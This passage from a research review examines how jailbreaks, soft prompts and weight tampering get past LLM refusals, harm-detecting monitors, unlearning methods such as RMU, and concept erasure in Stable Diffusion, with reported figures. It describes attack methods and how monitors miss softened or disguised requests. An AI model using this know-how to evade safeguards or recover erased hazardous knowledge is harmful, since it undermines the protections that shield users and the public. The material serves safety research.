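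The researchers conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. The test shows that the two directions do different things, but "No" is also a common way to begin a refusal. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a request about making a bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". The unchanged answer about the cake is therefore weak evidence about the model's judgement. In a reply on their forum post, one of the researchers suggested that the direction may simply elicit words of refusal.

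On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's hidden representation is closer to those of known harmful requests or to those of harmless ones. On persuasive rewordings that had got past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. These results suggest that, for at least some attacks, the models represented the requests as harmful but didn't refuse them.

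### Three jailbreaks, at the request and during the answer

Chua and colleagues extended the measurements into the answer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and computed the prompt-side directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. For the response-side directions they averaged the hidden representations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, harmful answers, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. To get harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction. The response-side directions, before scaling to length 1, are

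$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average for one kind of answer. The refusal direction compares two kinds of answer to harmful requests, so the subject matter mostly cancels out.

They then measured three classes of successful jailbreaks. DAN ("do anything now") gives the model a persona. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works. CodeAttack turns the request into a programming task. The table shows the pattern for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, where harm and refusal are well separated.

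| Prompt | Harm at the request | Refusal at the request | Harm during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN (persona) | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Below zero | Active | High |
| CodeAttack (code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

With persona framing, the harm registers but the refusal signal disappears, which fits the gap that Zhao and colleagues described. When PAIR rewrites a request, however, the harm reading is negative at nearly every layer, lower than for ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues think this is because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

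The PAIR result also conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction at the prompt. Under PAIR, that direction was active, but the model still answered. Either layer 27 is the wrong place to look for this attack, or a high reading along the refusal direction isn't enough to produce a refusal.

During the answer, harm readings for DAN and PAIR were high, close to those for direct harmful requests. The PAIR result matches the second prediction, since the model registered harm in its answer after missing it in the request. The response-side refusal reading also rose, but the model kept answering, and Chua and colleagues argue that this signal arrives too late to change the response.

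The readings for CodeAttack's answers were distinct from those for harmless answers but weaker than those for the other attacks. On Llama, the refusal reading was even negative in the late layers. The model may still have had information about the harm, because Chua and colleagues computed the directions without any such attacks, and harm written as code may show up along different ones. They suggest adding disguised requests to the examples used to extract directions.

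The clean division between persona framing and rewriting appears mainly on Llama. On Qwen, DAN and PAIR had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal at the request, while CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts. The two response-side directions were also much more alike on Qwen (a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, against 0.27 on Llama), so there they largely measure the same thing. Chua and colleagues found similar directions in three other model families but didn't run the attacks on those. They also took each response-side reading at the token where it peaked for that class of prompt, which probably makes the harm signal look stronger than it would in a monitor built without knowing where the peak falls. They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together.

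### When softer wording lowers the harm reading

A larger test on a newer model found that the model often fails to register harm when someone asks politely. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests. The blunt version states the aim outright, the direct one states it plainly, and the indirect one only implies it. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

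Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two separate graders each rated at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request. So in most cases the model did more than answer a milder question.

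Karne took a harm reading along the harmfulness direction at the last token of each request, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts. Across the three versions, the requests that Gemma answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 standard deviations, and those it refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9. For the 344 requests, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the one that Gemma answered. Here the model's refusals followed its harm reading fairly well, but the reading depended on how bluntly the user asked.

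A monitor that uses the same reading has the same weakness. Karne rebuilt Latent Guard for Gemma and set it to flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts. Among the indirect requests, it caught 66% of those Gemma refused but only 24% of those Gemma answered. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 75% that Zhao and colleagues reported, which is an accuracy on a different model without this limit on false alarms. Still, the harmfulness signal is less robust to rewording than their results suggested.

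The hypothesis therefore needs qualifying. Persona attacks do exploit a gap between registering harm and refusing. In other attacks, including many softened requests, the failure comes earlier, because the wording changes how the model represents the prompt. This is still input keying as defined here, but adding more phrasings to the training data will help only if it changes how the model represents the phrasings left out. Linking refusal more tightly to the harm reading won't help for requests whose reading is low to begin with. For those requests, a response-side measure has an advantage if the signal returns during the answer, as it did for PAIR on Llama. Karne didn't test this on Gemma. The advantage is smaller against CodeAttack, because the signal is also weak during the answer.

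### Changing tokens, layers and representations

Readings can only show what accompanies a refusal. To find causes, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) changed one part of a model or prompt at a time on three open models in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). When they changed tokens, they started from 500 successful adversarial suffixes and 500 successful prompts from AutoDAN, a program that produces readable jailbreaks. For every other change, they started from direct harmful requests that the models refused. The table shows the attack success rate after each change.

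| Change | Rate before | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one token, adversarial suffix | 100% | 26.6% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Replace one token, AutoDAN | 100% | 72.0% | 64.4% | 68.6% |
| Remove a run of layers | 0% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Switch off selected neurons | 0% | 46.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Push representations towards harmless ones | 0% | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

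The token results show that suffix attacks are fragile because they often depend on a few exact tokens, including the word "Sure" and the marker that closes the user's turn. An AutoDAN prompt's success depends on the meaning of the whole prompt, so swapping a single token seldom stops it. Accounts of jailbreaks based only on trigger words have trouble explaining this.

These falls overstate how easily a defender could stop the attacks. Zhao, Li and Sun tried replacing each token in turn, and counted an attack as stopped if any one replacement produced a harmless answer. A defender wouldn't know in advance which token to replace. Some replacements may also have garbled the harmful request itself, which would make the answer harmless without restoring a refusal.

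The other interventions made models answer requests that they had refused, as Arditi and colleagues' edit did. For the last row of the table, the researchers took the difference between the average harmless and harmful representations and used it to shift each harmful request's representation towards the harmless side, by half that representation's length. The shift was large, but the models still wrote answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, so it hadn't simply broken them.

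The location of the safety mechanism is less clear. Layer removal pointed to the early layers of Llama 2, with layer 2 involved most often and layers after the 13th hardly at all. But pushing the representations only in layers 22 to 28 still gave a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 66.8% for layers 2 to 8. The 92.8% again counts any success across the many ranges of layers tried, so it doesn't mean that one particular set of layers controls refusal.

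These changes don't show what a persona does inside the model. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied this in four open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same roleplay scenarios. Refusal rates on the harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without roleplay and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

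Each pair's score is the strength of the difference between its harmful and harmless versions under roleplay, divided by the strength of that difference without roleplay. A score of 1 means roleplay left the difference unchanged, and 0 means the difference disappeared. When roleplay overturned a refusal, the late layers scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures come from three of the models. Two of them also lost their usual standing instructions in the roleplay condition, which might have contributed, but Gemma 2, which had none in either condition, showed the same pattern.

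Editing the markers' hidden representations to restore the missing difference brought refusals back, in some settings to 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues treat that figure as exploratory because they chose and tested the settings on the same requests. In a later experiment on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads at the markers in Llama 3.1 8B with outputs recorded without the roleplay scenario, and the share of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. This is causal evidence that roleplay works partly by changing what happens between the request and the answer, while the request still registers as harmful.

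### Does the model act on the harm reading?

A direction in a model's hidden representations can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly and still play little part in the model's decision to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this with an attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as an agreeable opening phrase. The prompt stays the same, so its hidden representations can't change. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the attack cut the refusal rate from 100% to 3%, even though a probe on the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1 to the requests the model answered.

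Strengthening the harm signal by adding the harm direction during the answer brought refusals back for 42% of new test prompts, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same strength. Copying in the model's own hidden state from a refusal brought them back for 74%. The harm direction therefore has some causal influence, but it captures only part of what makes this model refuse. Kwon also found that the probe depended on the style of its training examples. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like those examples and 0.49 on ones phrased differently.

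To test what such a signal consists of, Karne edited Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. Without changing the text, Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect requests to the classifier's hidden representations. The classifier then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. It flagged 96% when the difference was computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless prompts. At least in this classifier, much of the apparent response to harm is a response to bluntness.

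Editing along a direction can also have unwanted effects. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted hidden representations to undo the effect of a roleplay scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that adding a direction to a model can produce the opposite of the expected behaviour, even when the direction distinguishes that behaviour very well.

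A monitor can use a harm reading that doesn't cause refusal, as long as the reading stays reliable when attackers change how they ask. A training method that pushes hidden representations along a direction also needs that direction to affect the model's decision. If the decision depends mostly on something else, the reading can improve while the behaviour stays the same.

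## What do soft prompts prove about refusal and unlearning in language models?

A text jailbreak can only produce hidden representations that some sequence of tokens leads to. A soft prompt doesn't have this limit, because its embedding vectors don't have to match those of any token. It is therefore the hardest test of the hypothesis's first prediction, that new inputs can recover blocked content with the weights unchanged.

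### How researchers find a soft prompt

The search starts with a request $x$, some adjustable vectors $e$ placed after it, and a target text $y$ that the researchers want the model to write. It looks for the vectors that make the target most likely:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, e, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the frozen model gives to the $i$-th of the target's $m$ tokens, given the request, the vectors and the target's earlier tokens. Vectors can change by tiny amounts, so the search can repeatedly calculate which small change to each number helps most and make it. A search over words can't do this because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Schwinn and colleagues got models to begin their replies by agreeing about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches for text did.

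Any text prompt is a list of embedding vectors, so the possible soft prompts of a given length include every text prompt of that length, plus many that match no text. A safety measure that withstood all of them would withstand every text prompt of that length. But a soft prompt that gets past the measure doesn't prove that a text prompt could.

The choice of target affects what a successful soft prompt shows. If the target is only an agreeable opening phrase, the model has to supply the rest of the answer. But if the target is the whole answer, the researchers have already supplied it, and the search may just store it in the vectors.

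### Getting past refusal training

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and the safety classifier LlamaGuard. They searched for separate vectors for each harmful request, and also for a single set that worked on 130 requests at once. They then tested the single set on requests not used in the search. On Llama 2 it worked 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% after briefly retraining the model to comply. The vectors can't have contained answers to requests the search never used, so the content must have come from the model's weights. Schwinn and colleagues scored these answers by phrase matching, so some may have been wrong. Still, the result agrees with the weight edit by Arditi and colleagues, which also removed refusal without teaching the model anything.

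Later defences have not solved the problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared several of them and had to limit how much of each vector the attacker could change, because unrestricted attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". The successful vectors were almost the same length as the original embeddings and pointed in almost the same direction.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) adjusted the embeddings of the request's own tokens instead of adding new ones. The changes were so small that each vector's nearest token was still the original one, so converting the vectors back to text gave the original request. Most of the answers stayed on topic. A model can therefore refuse a request but answer an almost identical input. More training on different wordings won't necessarily close gaps this small. The result also fits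 the rival explanation that neural networks are generally weak against optimised inputs.

Soft prompts seem to exploit details of the particular model they were found on. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that soft prompts found on one language model fail to transfer to others with embeddings of the same size.

A different model design may help against soft prompts. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take instructions about what kind of text to write from a separate channel, which it reads as it writes and which ordinary text can't alter. The steering withstood soft prompts that defeated it in comparison models, although unconstrained vectors still removed most of it. The tests measured control over the content and style of text in general, so they don't show how well the design would protect a refusal.

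### Recovering unlearned text

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 34.5% correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. With a soft prompt, the unlearned model answered up to 30.9% correctly. The soft prompts were optimized to make the model begin with an agreeable opening that didn't give away the answer. When they were optimized on a quarter of the questions, the model still answered 28.6% of the rest correctly.

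These figures make the soft prompt look more powerful than it was. The attack counted as successful on a question if any of many attempts contained the right answer, while the original model had only one try per question. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times, with more randomness in its choice of tokens and no soft prompt, produced the right answer for 27.8% of the questions. So repeated asking without the soft prompt could recover most of what the soft prompt did.

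The second test used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on this material and then made the model unlearn part of it. Soft prompts raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from at most 0.28 to at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the TOFU authors are fictional, an ordinary model has never learned anything about them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such a model as a control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They searched for soft prompts that would make a model write a given TOFU answer in full, and counted the vectors required. For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 vectors if it had never been trained on the material, 2.95 if it had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after any of seven unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically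 significant, so the search worked about as well on a model that had never learned the answers as on one that had.

Chen and colleagues even made models write random strings of characters, which can't have been in the training data. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400.

This means that making an unlearned model recite a passage is no evidence that the passage was still in its weights. It doesn't overturn the Harry Potter result, because there the model had to supply the answer itself.

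*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) found that one input vector could make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary text or nearly 800 random tokens, and that this capacity didn't depend on whether the text was familiar to the model. The 1,568 figure comes from a lenient test that gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, made the model continue from its own output, it got only 40% of the tokens right on average, because one early mistake caused errors in the tokens that followed.

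Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the target one token at a time, adding a token only after the model had reproduced all the previous ones. With this method, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without an error from a single vector. The vector had to supply about 4,400 bits of information beyond what the model could predict unaided. Each Llama vector has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

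The model can't use these vectors the way it would use a summary. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of an ordinary test question, the model almost completely lost its ability to answer correctly, even with the original text still in the prompt. They call this effect "brittle steering".

### Unlearning as a planted trigger

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is one of the most studied unlearning methods. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

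$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{x^f}\left\| z_\theta^f - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{x^r}\left\| z_\theta^r - z_{\text{ref}}^r \right\|^2$$

- $z_\theta^f$ and $z_\theta^r$ are the hidden representations, at one chosen layer, of text to forget and text to retain.
- $u$ is a random vector of length 1, fixed before training, and $c$ sets how far out along it the representations should go.
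- $z_{\text{ref}}^r$ is the original model's representation of the text to retain.
- $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the balance between forgetting and retaining, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts.

The first term pushes the representation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps the representations of other text unchanged.

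RMU has features of both input-keyed and output-keyed measures. Its loss applies to hazardous text wherever it appears, including in an answer. But a question about a hazardous topic usually contains the topic's vocabulary, so RMU can start disrupting the model while it is still processing the prompt.

Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain word appears. They took general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the texts the model was meant to forget. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so the change should have made little difference. Yet on these questions Zephyr 7B, an open model, was 19% less accurate after RMU than before. Six methods that instead train the model to make those texts less probable reduced its accuracy by 43% on average. Training against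 a model's output evidently doesn't stop a word in the prompt from triggering the measure.

The trigger also became stronger as the researchers increased $c$. Adding random noise to the representations of retained text during training recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and more than four-fifths for two of its variants.

This extends the prediction about over-refusal to unlearning, where a measure aimed at hazardous questions also worsens answers to harmless questions that share a word with them. Dang and colleagues go further and conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. Their experiment can't establish this on its own, because a model that had lost the knowledge might still answer badly when the word appears.

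The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* provides more direct evidence. It found that RMU mostly works by flooding the hidden representations with "junk" in hazardous contexts. Removing a single direction, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge. It did not recover all of that knowledge, so RMU does more than add junk.

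However, unlearning is usually different from refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* searched models unlearned by six methods and found a clean refusal direction in only one of them.

### Is the knowledge still in the weights?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting models in 11 ways. To keep the attacks from supplying the answers themselves, they searched for changes that worked across many questions. The table shows how often some of the models answered hazardous-biology questions correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

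| Model | Before attack | Best text attack | Best attack on internal vectors or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Text attacks recovered little of the unlearned knowledge. Attacks on the model itself recovered most of it under every unlearning method except TAR, which left the model struggling to write fluently. The most effective attacks retrained the model for 16 steps or fewer.

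Retraining has the same problem as a soft prompt in that it can add information. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model, which may mask how well the unlearning worked. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reduced this problem by retraining on loosely related material. Retraining on public medical articles was enough to bring back harmful knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

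*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better control. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering texts about the hazardous biology out of the training data. They then retrained these models, and others protected by circuit breaking, on general encyclopedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered ones didn't improve. Since the encyclopedia text didn't teach the filtered models this knowledge, the circuit-broken models must still have had it in their weights. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the relevant scientific papers.

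The same study shows why searching across many questions isn't a sufficient safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues used one set of questions to optimise changes to the vectors at the input and at deeper layers, then tested those changes on other questions. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, though the models had hardly any knowledge to recover. The scores didn't rise in the same way when the models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives.

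O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for taking multiple-choice tests. On the standard version of the biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Some of the recovery that Che and colleagues measured may come from such tricks, although choosing the longest answer couldn't by itself explain scores of 57% or more.

### Steering towards safety

The same kind of control can make a model safer. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjusted the embeddings of a prompt's own tokens to make the answers less harmful. They tried small random changes, scored the answers with OpenAI's moderation classifier, and moved the embeddings in the direction that lowered the score. As in the jailbreak version, the token nearest each embedding never changed, so the visible prompt stayed the same.

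On 2,000 harmful prompts disguised with techniques such as roleplay, the number of flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. The zeros are partly a result of the procedure, because the same classifier was used to guide the search and to evaluate the final answers. The results still show that tiny changes to the input can move a model from a harmful answer to a safe one.

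Saglam and Kalogerias also ran the search in reverse but did not get meaningfully harmful answers. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training makes the area around a refused prompt hard to attack. But *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* succeeded with changes that also left the text intact, so the failure probably had more to do with the random search, which has little to guide it when nearly every answer is safe.

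The vectors steered these models away from harmful answers, so the safer answers don't show that the harmful ones had been keyed to the wording of the prompt. A soft prompt that gets past a refusal may have worked the same way, so it shows only that the model can still produce the forbidden output. It doesn't show whether the safety measure was keyed to the input, because unrestricted vectors can also override measures keyed to the output.

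To test whether knowledge survived unlearning, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. This means running the same search on both, with the same number of tries and a target that doesn't contain the answers, then checking whether both models answer new questions correctly. If the search extracts as much from the model that never learned the material, it doesn't show that the unlearned model retained anything. The same control matters for image generators.

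Researchers can test for input keying by rewording the request, as they did with refusals. Chen and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model, with ordinary chat formatting, revealed all the supposedly unlearned material when they paraphrased the questions by hand. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found a similar weakness in ELM, where adding Hindi filler text to the questions brought accuracy back to 57.3%. RMU and TAR withstood the same kinds of prompt, but with RMU, knowledge can remain in the weights even when rewording doesn't bring it out.

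## Can a new input bring back a concept erased from an image generator?

In 2023, Pham and colleagues found a new input that got around a concept erasure method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), without changing the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues had introduced ESD earlier that year in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, where they wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Earlier safeguards for Stable Diffusion, such as a filter on finished pictures, were separate software that a user could switch off, whereas ESD changed the model itself. The way ESD and a second method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), use the concept's name helps explain why a new input can get around the erasure.

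### How ESD uses the name

ESD needs only the original model and the name of the concept. It keeps one copy of the denoising network frozen and retrains another. At each training step, the second copy partly draws a picture from the name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished latent twice, once with the name as the prompt and once without a prompt. The difference between the predictions is what the name contributes to the picture, and the second copy learns to do the opposite:

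$$\epsilon_\theta(z, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_0(z) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(z, c) - \epsilon_0(z)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen network, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the one in training, $z$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the encoded name, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the same difference that appears in the bracket. So if the prompt-free prediction does not change, giving the retrained model the name steers the picture away from the concept, and stronger guidance steers it further away.

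The only prompt in this target is the name. How training affects the network's response to other prompts depends on which layers change, and Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the encoded prompt enters the network. When they erased "Van Gogh" this way, the style disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u retrains the other layers, which help to draw a concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it. It also removed traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that don't ask for it. ESD-u is thus less closely tied to the name, although its training signal still comes from the name.

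They tested ESD on ten kinds of object, using prompts of the form "an image of a" followed by the object's name. A classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. It also recognised the other nine objects less often (63.2%, down from 78.2%). Sometimes ESD removed only an object's most distinctive features, such as the crosses on churches, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures after churches had been erased. A larger $\eta$ erases more but does more damage to other concepts. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

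*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering related ones. This criticism applies even more to UCE.

### How UCE uses the name

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the cross-attention layers directly, without any training. Each of these layers multiplies every encoded token of the prompt by two matrices. One produces a "key", which determines which parts of the picture the token affects, and the other produces a "value", which determines what it adds there. UCE replaces each matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

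$$\sum_{i}\left\| W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^{*} \right\|^2 + \sum_{j}\left\| W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \right\|^2$$

The first sum covers the names to erase. Each $c_i$ encodes a name, such as a painter's, and $c_i^{*}$ encodes a substitute, such as "art". The second sum covers concepts $c_j$ that should stay as they are. An exact formula gives the best $W$, so the edit takes less than a minute. The version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) has a third term, which helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the formula works.

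*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as "enforcing linear constraints on specific text embeddings". Those constraints also determine what happens to every other input. For a single erased concept $c$ with substitute $c^{*}$, rearranging the formula gives the new matrix's effect on any encoding $x$:

$$W x = W_{\text{old}}\,\big(x + s(x)\,(c^{*} - c)\big)$$

The number $s(x)$ depends on $x$ and on the listed encodings. Ideally it is close to 1 for the erased name and close to 0 for everything on the list to preserve. The layer receives "art" in place of the painter's name if $s(x)$ is 1, and its input is unchanged if $s(x)$ is 0.

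The same $s(x)$ applies to the keys and values in every cross-attention layer, so the edited generator produces exactly the image the original would have produced from a slightly altered encoding of the prompt. UCE is almost literally an input filter, because it leaves the other layers unchanged. Erasing one concept removes at most one of the several hundred directions in the encodings, the difference between the concept's name and its substitute.

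This also explains why UCE does so little damage to other concepts. In Gandikota and colleagues' test on the ten objects, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, and its accuracy on the others was 79.8%, slightly higher than before the edit. They could erase 100 artists at once before picture quality suffered. But because the edit is so narrow, other inputs can still produce the erased concept.

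### Finding an embedding to replace the name

To look for other routes, Pham and colleagues used textual inversion, the form of embedding inversion that Gal and colleagues had invented for personal photographs. It looks for the vector $v$ that best stands in for a word:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z, c(v)\big) \big\|^2$$

The search starts with example pictures of the concept and adds known noise $\epsilon$ to their latents, which gives $z$. The frozen network then predicts the noise from $z$ and $c(v)$, the encoding of a short prompt in which $v$ replaces a word. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures, noise and noise levels. The loss is the same one that trained the generator, but here only $v$ changes. If the network predicts the noise well with some $v$, that vector works as a new name for what the pictures have in common.

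They applied this to all seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion as of September 2023, using version 1.4. Five of the methods, including ESD and UCE, change the model's weights. Of the other three in this group, Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the name as a related or broader concept, Forget-Me-Not weakens the network's attention to the name, and Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else, such as a clown, when the prompt names a celebrity. The remaining two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model during image generation without changing its weights.

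The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when the prompt contained the concept's name and when it contained the inverted embedding instead. The averages are for ten objects and two film stars.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, by embedding | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77.9% | | 90.9% | |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
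| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Average accuracy across the seven methods rose from 9.89% to 57.94% for objects. For celebrities, Pham and colleagues report a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although the figures in their table average about 65.6%. For painting styles, the volunteers' average rating of likeness rose from 1.31 to 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 5.

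Some concepts were clear exceptions to the averages. With Forget-Me-Not, "church" and "English springer" (a breed of dog) stayed at 0% and "chain saw" reached only 0.2%, even though "parachute" went from 2.0% to 93.4%. With Selective Amnesia, "chain saw" reached 2.0% and the springer 8.2%. Pham and colleagues say that in the few cases where inversion failed, the models could also draw poorly when given unrelated prompts. That would make the erasure less impressive, but the samples they show are of Van Gogh's style, so they don't establish whether the same thing happened with "church". The published settings for Forget-Me-Not covered only people, and Pham and colleagues tuned it for objects until the erasure looked effective. They may have retrained some of these models more heavily than others.

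In other cases, an embedding fitted to photographs worked better than the object's name had in the original model. The original model drew a recognisable church 79.6% of the time, while the ESD model with the embedding did so 87.4% of the time. For chain saws, the rate was 68.6% for the original model and 86.6% for Safe Latent Diffusion with the embedding.

### Did the embedding supply the concept?

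The soft prompts in the previous section could make a language model output text that was not in its training data. If textual inversion could likewise make an image generator produce pictures of things it had never learned, recovering a church would not be evidence that the erased model still had the concept. Pham and colleagues ran two experiments to test this.

The first experiment used the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. A search of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images of the kind Stable Diffusion learned from, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Inversion worked much worse for the last two. The second experiment compared two small models trained on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them.

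These results support the argument by showing that inversion depends on what the model has learned. But the evidence is sample pictures without success rates, and inversion that works much worse may still work sometimes. Gal and colleagues originally used inversion to reproduce toys that the model had never encountered. This can work when a new object is made of familiar parts, and a church has many of those. A closer control would be a version of Stable Diffusion trained without churches, like the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology. If inversion produced a recognisable church from that model 20% of the time, an 87.4% success rate on the ESD model would be strong evidence that the concept had survived, but if it did so 80% of the time, the ESD result would be very weak evidence.

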